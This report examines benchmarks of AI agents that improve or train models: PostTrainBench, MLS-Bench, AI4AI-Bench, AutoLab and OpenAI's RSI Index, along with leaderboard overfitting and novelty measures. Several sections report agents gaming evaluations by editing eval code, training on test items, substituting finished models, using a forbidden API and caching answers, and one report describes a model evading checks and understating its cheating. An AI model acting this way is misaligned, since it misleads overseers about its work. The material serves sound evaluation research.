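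Skipping verification can make progress look greater than it is. When Luo and colleagues removed the significance check from HarnessBank, the final harness stayed the same, but the search kept recording progress in 62 to 76% of rounds after real improvement had stopped. In a separate test, the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the best of 15 versions, which had scored 73.3% on 15 programming tasks but scored 53.3% on a second run. Reliable verification takes many attempts because halving the noise requires about four times as many.

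### How feedback wears out a test

Reusing the same tasks for verification saves money but can make the scores less accurate. Suppose someone designs *t* models without seeing any test results, then scores them all on *N* questions. The largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log *t* / *N*), so it stays small on a big test even with thousands of models. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that if people see one model's score before they design the next, the error can grow as √(*t*/*N*) in the worst case.

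A small example shows how. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin flips, so that nobody can really do better than 50% on new questions of this kind. Submit 400 random answer sheets:

1. By luck, each sheet's score differs from 50% by about 1.3 points on average.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50% and reverse every answer on those that score below it. Each sheet now has about 51.3% of the answers right.
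3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 400 sheets give.

The majority combines 400 weak clues about every answer and has an expected score of about 69%. Picking the best of the 400 sheets would give about 55%. The extra 14 points come from using the scores to design the final submission, whose true accuracy is still 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It shows a team a new, rounded score only if the score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of three points, the leaderboard would show the same score for most of the 400 random sheets, so the attacker would not know which ones to reverse. RuHarness's rule for accepting changes has a similar effect because it requires a gain of more than five points on the validation tasks.

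This protection takes a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the Ladder needs about *M*/*ε*³ test examples to keep the error below *ε* when one participant has *M* accounts. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples, and protecting against a participant with ten accounts instead of one takes ten times as many. A research agent that runs many copies of itself would create the same problem if each copy had its own account.

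### Why people overfitted so little

In practice, heavy reuse of test data has done less damage than the worst case allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictive model. Teams can see their scores on a public leaderboard during a contest, but separate data decides the final ranking. The public and final scores agreed well, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNet, a heavily used set of labelled photographs. When researchers tested models on newly collected photographs, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

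Automated tuning can also be fairly safe from overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of tuning runs showed none of the overfitting it looked for.

This is partly because contestants want a good model and rarely submit random answers to attack the leaderboard. Questions with many possible answers also help, because a low score then gives less information about which answer is right. The size of the test set probably matters most. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 5.3 on 89.

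Evolving a harness on Terminal-Bench lacks most of these protections. The benchmark is small, and the agent that edits the harness reads full records of the attempts, whereas a Kaggle team gets one number per submission. The agent can copy a file path or a working sequence of commands into the harness. The Ladder would not prevent this kind of overfitting, because it limits only the information revealed through scores. A trustworthy result needs tasks that the editing agent has never seen.

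## Benchmarks that ask an agent to train a better model

Another group of benchmarks has the agent train a model, rather than evolve a harness around a model whose weights stay fixed. The agent's grade is the trained model's score. The speedruns work this way too, but they only measure how well the model predicts text. The newer benchmarks also measure whether the model can solve mathematics problems, write code or use tools, which is closer to what AI companies want from a successor.

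RE-Bench (2024) was an early test of agents on open-ended machine-learning research, and it included human results for comparison. Kwa and colleagues (2025) combined it with a set of software tasks to track the length of jobs AI systems can complete.

### PostTrainBench

A base model has only learned to continue text, so it often fails to answer a question in a usable form. Post-training turns it into an assistant through example answers, reinforcement learning or both. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents this task.

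Each of the 28 tasks pairs one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven tests. The agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It can use any method as long as it does not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or start from a different model.

The human reference is the version of each model that its own developers post-trained. To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each one the weight

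1 / (developers' score − base model's score)

and scale the weights to add up to one. A point therefore counts for more on a test where the developers gained little. The weighted score rises in a straight line with the average share of the gap that the agent closes. It is 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' versions, so the best early agent, Claude Opus 4.6, closed 36% of the gap with its score of 23.2%.

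| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
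| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The third column shows a baseline without training, in which the base models get a prompt that includes a few worked examples and leaves out the usual chat format. Opus's overall lead over this baseline comes entirely from BFCL. On the other six tests, training by Opus closed 27% of the gap on average, and the baseline prompt closed 28%.

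Much of the early progress came from getting models to answer in the right form. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%, so a base model that scores 8.5% is mostly failing to give a valid answer. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily by fixing such problems. They thought that matching the developers would take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

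Agents beat the developers in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to do well on only one test. The agent was also unreliable. Its average on BFCL was 30.8%, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, which is consistent with one run at 89% and two at the untrained score of 1.5%.

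### Newer results

OpenAI uses a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with three of the base models, four of the tests and a five-hour limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the score is the share of the gap between the base model and the developers' version that the agent closes. The July launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports scores of 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 51.5% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and 38.8% for GPT-5.5.

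Given twice as much time, Opus 4.6 closed about 38% of the gap on the same four tests in the full benchmark. The comparison is rough because the full benchmark includes Gemma, but it suggests that agents improved substantially within a few months. Agents have also post-trained models outside benchmarks. The Decoder reported that Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, from a fairly vague prompt.

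Other developers have built harnesses specifically for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that raised scores on PostTrainBench, including DataMaster, which keeps a tree of alternative datasets and shares useful discoveries between branches. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that another, AutoTrainess, includes human expertise about training. Some of the credit for its results therefore belongs to the people who designed the workflow.

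### Cheating and the judge

In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added a language-model judge, which checks each run's code and data for forbidden material. If the judge finds cheating, the run gets the base model's score.

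In a later group of agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once renamed copied functions but kept the same logic and test cases. It also trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, a form of contamination that is harder to notice and could happen by accident.

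Agents substituted a different model less often. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developers' finished version and admitted this in a code comment. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API, but did so hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its working context.

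Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, but the pattern is not consistent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The judge can flag honest work as cheating or miss real cheating, and stronger agents may be harder to catch. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test in which AISI told the model, Sol, to reach impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. Sol sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it expected. Its final summary often omitted or played down the cheating, although its private reasoning had described it as cheating. A judge that reads only the code and the summary would not see that reasoning.

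Agents in PostTrainBench can run the evaluation script as they work, so even an honest run is not a fully held-out test. One agent tested its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems before its final round of training, so it had already seen how its model scored on most of the final test.

### MLS-Bench and methods that generalize

An agent can succeed on PostTrainBench with a recipe that works for only one model and one test. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to reward methods that work more widely. The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function. The new version is tested in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size.

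Several rules block easier ways to raise the score. The agent can edit only the component under study and cannot change settings that every method shares, such as the batch size. Where a bigger model could help, the evaluator rejects any submission with too many parameters. In trials without this limit, some oversized models beat the best human method.

Each task also includes at least three human-designed methods, which have to reproduce their published performance inside the benchmark's code. If Lyu and colleagues shrink an experiment to save compute, the smaller version has to rank those methods in the published order. This check is sensible, though a new method could still behave differently at full size.

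On each measurement, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5, which leaves room above the human record. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in the different settings:

task score = (*S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

Suppose one method scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 in three settings, and another scores 0.4 in all three. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.42 against 0.40, but its geometric mean is only 0.26. Under this rule, a method that does no better than the worst human method in even one setting can get zero for the whole task.

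Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 out of 100 on its first test and 36.0 on its final submission, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. It beat the human methods in two areas, robotics and optimization. Each agent had at most 20 actions and three tests per task, so these results probably underestimate what the same models could do with more time. Newer models are also stronger.

Lyu and colleagues also ran two automated searches that had access to only two of the three settings. Scores in those two held steady or rose, while scores in the third fell. In another experiment, agents could replace two of their full-size test runs with a larger number of runs on smaller models, as human researchers do. Four of the five agents did worse with this option, which suggests that they were poor at choosing informative experiments.

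Experts who read the submissions found that most of them recombined parts of the human methods the agents had been shown. A review of solutions to another benchmark, AutoLab, examines this kind of recombination more closely.

### How rarely agents change the learning algorithm

The agents in PostTrainBench could have used any training method, but nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and they always used it as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into data and settings.

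*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency directly by giving agents ten research projects, each with a working algorithm for a different problem, such as aligning a model with human preferences or removing unneeded weights. The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the code, using a quick proxy test. The evaluation pipeline then discards everything except the code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on a test the agent could not run.

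A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, though that count includes submissions that changed the training data but not the algorithm.

The submissions that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest, on a scale where the original algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1. Stronger agents changed the learning process more often, so the difference does not prove that such changes caused the higher scores. Agents also tried such changes more often with more reasoning effort, from 8% of the time at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

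The most successful change came in a project where a model learns to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. Some agents wrote a program that computed the best moves, then trained the model to imitate them, which led to a perfect score. This was a good solution, but it works only when a program can compute the right answer. AI4AI-Bench tests each change on a single project, so unlike MLS-Bench, it cannot show whether an improvement would help elsewhere.

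That one project also strongly affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort and 0.225 at maximum effort. Without the puzzles, the averages would be 0.209 and 0.231, so maximum effort would score higher. Each model attempted each project only once per effort level, so a single lucky or unlucky run could decide such comparisons.

### Choosing the ends of the scale

Scores on different tests have to be put on a common scale before anyone can average them. The usual formula is

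(agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

PostTrainBench uses the developers' version as its reference, while AI4AI-Bench uses a perfect result. The choice can change which agent wins, as these scores from PostTrainBench show:

| | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Developers' version | 87.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% | 28.0% |

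With the developers' version as the reference, GPT-5.2 closes 35.5/66.6 = 53% of the gap on GSM8K and 15.2/27.7 = 55% on GPQA, an average of 54%. GPT-5.4 ranks higher, with an average of 56%, because it closes 42% of the gap on GSM8K and 70% on GPQA.

If the reference score is 100%, GPT-5.2 closes 45% of the first gap (35.5 of 79.6 points) and 17% of the second (15.2 of 91.5 points), an average of 31%. GPT-5.4 closes 35% and 21%, an average of 28%, so it ranks below GPT-5.2.

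Both calculations use the same models and answers. GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead on GPQA is large compared with what the developers achieved but small compared with what remains before a perfect score. A human reference helps show whether an agent could replace the people who did the work. With a perfect score as the reference, no agent can exceed the top of the scale, but a small model may be unable to reach it. The difference between these two agents is also well within the variation between runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

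The starting point matters too. If GPQA's zero were 25%, the score from guessing, GPT-5.2 would have made no progress on it.

Some measurements need converting before the formula gives a meaningful result. In one AI4AI-Bench project, an agent lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, where a perfect predictor would score 1. Applying the formula directly to perplexity gives 71% of the possible improvement. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so Chi and colleagues use its logarithm, which falls from 3.98 to 2.79 and gives 30%.

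OpenAI also limits each PostTrainBench Lite score to the range from 0 to 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the developers and no penalty for making the model worse. If half an agent's attempts close 20% of the gap and the other half make the model worse by the same amount, its score would average zero without these limits, but the reported average is 10%.

### Time, money and lucky runs

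These benchmarks limit GPU time but not the cost of running the agent. Model use for a full set of PostTrainBench tasks cost $600 to $750 with Opus 4.6 and less than $35 with GPT-5.2, which scored only 1.8 points lower. The money spent on Opus would have covered model use for about 20 attempts with GPT-5.2. But each set also required up to $840 of GPU time, and at that price the total cost with Opus was less than twice the total with GPT-5.2.

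The time limit can also favour some agents. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit. A shorter test would hide that advantage. A dollar limit would be more useful to a company deciding which agent to use, though results would change with prices.

An agent's best run matters to a company that can test every model the agent produces and keep one, while the average is a better guide for a company that will run the agent only once. PostTrainBench reports the average of three runs for the leading agents but a single run for many others. AI4AI-Bench scores the last three saved versions of each model and keeps the best score. It does the same for the original algorithm, which should cancel most of the selection bias.

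### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines several tests into a single number, the RSI Index, named after recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The system card describes five self-improvement tests:

- fixing 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments
- writing fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model (NanoGPT)
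- PostTrainBench Lite
- MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competitions

The launch announcement gives results for the first four alongside the index:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Kernels | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
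| Plain average of the four | 47.3% | 45.8% | 26.1% | 30.2% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

OpenAI must weight or rescale the results in the index, or include something else. The index is not a plain average of these four scores, and it cannot be a plain average of all five tests because Luna would then need 105% on the fifth. The method affects the ranking, since Luna is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the index but behind it on three of the four tests and on their plain average.

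Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, notes that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 57.9% is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close the model is to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figure or tell which abilities produced the 16.2-point rise.

The individual tests are easier to interpret. The NanoGPT score, for example, is the share of training time the agent saves, so Sol's 9.69% means training runs about 1.11 times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training runs about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI warns that success on this test does not show that a model could run a frontier-scale training project.

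In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI discusses the same five tests separately, without a combined index. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, compared with 28 for Sol. That is a clear improvement on work that took experienced researchers hours or days, but OpenAI says the score is still below its indicative threshold for "High" self-improvement capability.

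None of these numbers measures AI R&D acceleration, and without a swap test, the index cannot show whether newer models are better at improving their successors.

### When a test runs out of room

When scores are near the maximum, an agent that cuts its failures from 4% to 2% halves its error rate but gains only two points. Faulty questions can also lower the highest achievable score without anyone noticing. OpenAI dropped one earlier self-improvement test, Monorepo-Bench, because models were close to its limit, and another, OPQA, because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions.

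Replacing a test makes it possible to measure further improvement, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Rank and colleagues plan to add harder tests and newer base models to PostTrainBench, which will change both ends of its scale. To allow comparison, researchers have to run older agents on the new version, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.5 alongside GPT-5.6.

MLE-Bench Revised gives each new solution a percentile rank among a set of strong solutions that OpenAI generates beforehand with extra compute. If OpenAI rebuilt the set with a stronger model, the same solution would get a lower rank.

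Developers can also train agents on benchmarks. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train a language model to do post-training. Chi and colleagues likewise designed their scale to give useful feedback for reinforcement learning. Such training may make agents better researchers, but it may also teach them habits that suit only this kind of benchmark, so developers will need to test them on other kinds of research problems.

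## Invention or recombination: a review of 252 solutions

A solution can score equally well by using a new idea or by applying old ones skilfully. To find out which is more common, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had seven language models attempt each of 36 research and engineering tasks three times. They took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in total, and sorted them by the kind of idea behind them. They accepted only three solutions as using a new approach.

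### The tasks

The tasks come from a benchmark that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoLab*. Fifteen ask the agent to speed up ordinary software, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve GPU kernels. The agent starts with code that works but is deliberately poor, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. A human expert's solution, which the agent never sees, sets the scale. On tasks about speed,

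score = ½ × log(*B*/*A*) / log(*B*/*R*)

where *B*, *A* and *R* are the running times of the starting code, the agent's code and the human reference. If the starting code takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 1, an agent that reaches 10 seconds scores 0.25, and one that matches the reference scores 0.5. Full marks require 0.01 seconds, a 10,000-fold speed-up where the expert managed 100-fold.

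Tasks with a bounded measure, such as accuracy, use a different scale, on which matching the reference earns full marks. An agent that matches the expert on these tasks cannot raise its score by inventing something better.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score in the review, 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 in each model's best runs, so weaker models could often reach a good solution, but mainly did so less reliably. The best runs therefore give a generous picture of what each model can do.

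### Eight kinds of solution

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions. For each one, it received the code changes, the agent's notes and a description of the standard technique for the task, but not the human reference.

| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changed only numbers, such as a learning rate |
| Training signal or data | Changed the reward, the loss or the training data |
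| Structural swap | Replaced the starting method with one textbook algorithm |
| Stack of known techniques | Combined two or more established improvements |
| Search and hardcode | Wrote a program to find an answer, then copied the answer into the code |
| Evaluator exploit | Avoided the intended work through a weakness in the test |
| Novel approach | Used an idea clearly outside the standard methods for the task |
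| Other | Left the work incomplete, broken or impossible to classify |

Solutions that stacked known techniques were the largest group for every model and made up 111 of the 252 solutions (44.0%). One task was to speed up a text search. A Claude agent earned full marks by building an inverted index, a standard structure that lists the documents containing each word, and then adding about a dozen familiar refinements, such as caching and precomputed scores, over more than 20 rounds.

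Sixteen solutions (6.3%) were evaluator exploits and three (1.2%) were novel. The other 122 fell into the remaining five categories. Li and colleagues told the model to choose an ordinary category in uncertain cases. They then checked every solution it had labelled novel and kept the label only if the core idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

### The three novel solutions

GLM-5.2 designed a reversible circuit that compares numbers without spare working bits. The design uses Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third is 1, to split up the data and later restore it. It combines these gates with a standard way of writing logical functions.

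Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It built its solution around optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving, so that the program could shift the existing picture and correct the remaining errors.

LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits in its weights as possible. The usual method ranks weights by how strongly each affects the error. LongCat instead found a few bits in the layers that rescale signals, where a little damage affects every later layer.

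All three solutions use familiar components, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Video compression, for example, has relied on motion estimates and corrections for decades. Li and colleagues consider the solutions novel because they use an insight about the task that standard approaches would not suggest. "Novel" here means new to the task, and under a stricter definition the number of novel solutions could be zero.

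The judge's instructions also weaken the LongCat case. One of their examples of possible novelty was turning a bit-flip attack into a search for the weight whose removal makes the network collapse, which is close to a description of LongCat's solution. The instructions gave no such hint for most other tasks, so the judge may have overlooked equally original ideas. LongCat also comes from Meituan, where most of the reviewers work.

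None of the three solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the models with the highest best-run scores. This is weak evidence that stronger models are no more inventive, because if all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel solution, there would be a 36% chance that none of the three came from either of those two.

### Exploits and the lesson that spread one

Xu, Huang and colleagues tried to make AutoLab hard to cheat. They hid the final test inputs, gave a score of zero to any agent that altered protected files, and had another AI agent look for shortcuts in each task beforehand. Agents still found shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to count the edits needed to turn one piece of text into another, for a million pairs. A Claude agent worked out how the test generated its "random" pairs, recreated them all during the warm-up, and stored the answers. Once timing began,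 it only had to look them up, and it scored 1.0.

GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 exploits. Exploits made up 22% of its best solutions, compared with 4% for the other six models combined. They could affect the ranking, because GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 0.015 on best runs, which over 36 tasks amounts to about half the points available on a single task.

An exploit can also pass from one task to another. In a separate experiment, each model wrote down lessons from a task it had finished, then used them on other tasks of the same type. Good lessons helped, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote notes that focused on checking constraints and going back to the last working version. The number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

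Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking" as useful general knowledge. One of its next tasks was to speed up SHA-256, which turns data into a fixed-length fingerprint. Gemini computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score on the task rose by 0.620, although the calculation ran no faster.

That one exploit added 0.033 to Gemini's average over the 19 tasks in the experiment. The reported average change was +0.003, so without the exploit the lessons would have appeared to lower Gemini's best scores by about 0.03. An agent that improves by keeping whatever worked can also keep an exploit, which will make its memory look more useful than it is.

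### How firm is the count of three?

Li and colleagues did not recheck the solutions that the model had called ordinary, so the human check could only lower the number of novel ones. If the model was wrong about 5% of those 249, about 15 solutions would be novel, nearly as many as the exploits. Checking a random sample of the 249 would have shown how often the model made this mistake.

Chance also makes the rate uncertain. If the solutions were independent, three in 252 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 3.4%. The real uncertainty is larger because seven models attempted each task, so the solutions are not fully independent.

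The review also has no human comparison. Experts given the same few hours and the same scoring rule might also have written mostly inverted indexes and caches. The tasks reward only the score, and the review kept only the highest-scoring of three runs, so a new idea that ran slightly slower than a well-tuned old one would have been left out. Finally, all the runs took place between June and 10 July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

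ASI-Arch's developers reported a higher figure, with 6.6% of the components in their best designs classed as original. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues counted whole solutions rather than components.

### Why agents settle on familiar methods

How an agent searches may explain some of the shortage of new ideas. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent that kept refining its current best design and avoided risks after failures. The paper suggests reserving every *k*th experiment for a mechanism the agent has never tried, even if it seems unlikely to work. The proposal comes from a single run, and nobody has yet shown that it produces better inventions.

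The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also committed to weak approaches too early, even though the researchers had asked them to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, a period that a second agent could end early. The people who had originally studied the same questions said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. The agents had apparently started sensibly but, unlike the human researchers, had not moved on from their early ideas.

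Memory can also hold an agent back. Li and colleagues stopped runs near the midpoint and compared the original agent's next version with that of a fresh copy, which had the same code but none of the notes or history. The original did better on average for six of the seven models. But in one GPU task, DeepSeek had tried the stronger algorithm early, found it slow and abandoned it. The fresh copy tried that algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

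### Measuring distance from earlier work

A computer can check thousands of ideas for novelty by comparing their text with earlier papers. A language model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their vectors. This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

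Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used this measure on 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields. For each idea, an AI system was given five published papers and told to propose something new. The ideas lay at an average distance of 0.322 from the centre of their five papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The ideas were also closer to one another (0.554) than human papers in the same area were (0.599).

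The human papers had an advantage in the first comparison because a paper can cite another for a dataset or a side remark and be about something else, whereas the AI systems had to work from all five papers. Four of the five language models were also fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. But model size does not seem to explain the narrow range of ideas, because those from GPT-5.4, the strongest model, were the most alike.

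Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a question and a method. The question was absent from the five starting papers in only 10.5% of the ideas, which suggests that the systems rarely reconsidered the problem they started with. The method was absent from those papers in 90.4% of the ideas, but this is weak evidence of invention, since a method can be missing from five papers and standard everywhere else.

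Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Antoniades and colleagues as further evidence that original ideas remain rare even when a search is aimed directly at diversity and novelty.

Distance between texts is a poor test of whether any single idea is new. An old method described in unfamiliar words can look new, and nonsense can be even further from the literature. A real breakthrough on an old problem may share most of its vocabulary with the failed attempts.

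### Asking experts

An expert can recognise an old idea in new words only if they know the original. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts examined research documents written by language models and found significant levels of plagiarism. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at detecting it. Some of the disguised borrowing had passed several filters and an earlier expert review.

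Reviewers are likely to find more borrowing if they search for a specific source than if they only judge whether an idea seems new. Even a careful search cannot prove that no source exists. Experts can also be too strict about what counts as new, because almost any design resembles something in the literature if it is described generally enough.

### Rediscovering what people found later

Another test gives a model a problem whose solution appeared after its training cutoff. If the model finds the solution, it has not simply reproduced it from its training data.

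In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) tried this with recent chip design papers in an experiment called the Gauntlet. One language model read the first three pages of each paper and wrote a description of the problem. A second proposed five solutions without seeing the paper. A third then read the full paper and judged whether each proposal matched the published solution and whether it would work. Of 475 proposals, it classed 232 (about 49%) as exact rediscoveries and 239 as different but viable.

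The paper's totals are inconsistent. It gives the number of source papers as 85 in some places and 95 in others, but only 95 fits the total of 475 at five proposals per paper. It reports a success rate of 95%, but 471 viable proposals out of 475 would be 99%. An earlier passage describes 165 runs, with exact rediscovery in only 32% of them.

The model may also have remembered some solutions from its training data, which ended in May 2025. Of the 95 papers, 78 came from a conference held the following month, and some of these may already have been online as preprints. The 17 papers from a 2026 conference are a better test because they are less likely to have been in the training data.

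The problem descriptions may also have helped. A paper's first pages usually summarize its solution. Sankaralingam reports that people checked every description for leaked solutions, but a description written by a model that has seen the answer can still hint at it, for example by mentioning exactly the constraints that the solution satisfies. Because a language model judged the designs, "viable" means plausible on paper.

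Models do much worse when they have to find the problem themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and general methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A rediscovery test gives no credit for a good idea that people missed, so *IdeaTaste* had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. The ideas that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

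Checks for memorization can be wrong. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that its check had labelled a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model released in October 2025.

### Removing the new part

An ablation removes one component from a design and tests what remains. It can show whether the supposedly new part contributes anything or familiar techniques produce the whole gain. Li and colleagues did not run ablations on their three novel solutions, so it is unclear how much of each score came from the new idea.

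The result of an ablation can depend on what else is in the design. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and the running times with different improvements are as follows:

| | Without the new idea | With the new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Without known techniques | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
| With known techniques | 20 seconds | 18 seconds |

Adding the new idea to the original program halves its running time, but removing it from the finished program adds only 2 seconds. The effects differ because the new idea and the known techniques remove much of the same waste. The removal test alone makes the idea look minor, while testing the program with neither, each alone, and both reveals the overlap.

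Ablation measures how useful a component is but does not show whether anyone has used it before. A convincing claim of invention requires both an ablation and a serious search for earlier versions of the idea.

### Can language models judge research?

Each of these large studies used a language model for part of its judging, whether to classify solutions, compare proposals with papers, or separate questions from methods. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

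Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was probably better than guessing but clearly worse than people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. There is no sign of improvement, though a score slightly below 50% on so few pairs does not show that a model's taste is worse than random.

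The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, and used only strongly held judgments. This made the labels more consistent but probably removed many of the hardest choices. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

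These results are a reason to place less trust in a single model's judgement of novelty, particularly for the 249 solutions that no person rechecked. They do not discredit the review of 252 solutions, because recognising a textbook algorithm in a program is easier than predicting which project will be worthwhile.

### How much invention people do

People also make much of their progress by combining known ideas. Tang and Yang, who are critical of AI-generated ideas, note that scientific discovery often depends on recombining earlier knowledge in unusual ways. The NanoGPT speedrun is a rough human comparison. By METR's classification, ideas invented during the contest account for only about 14% of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If human experts mostly recombine known ideas when trying to beat a score, it is unsurprising that agents do too.

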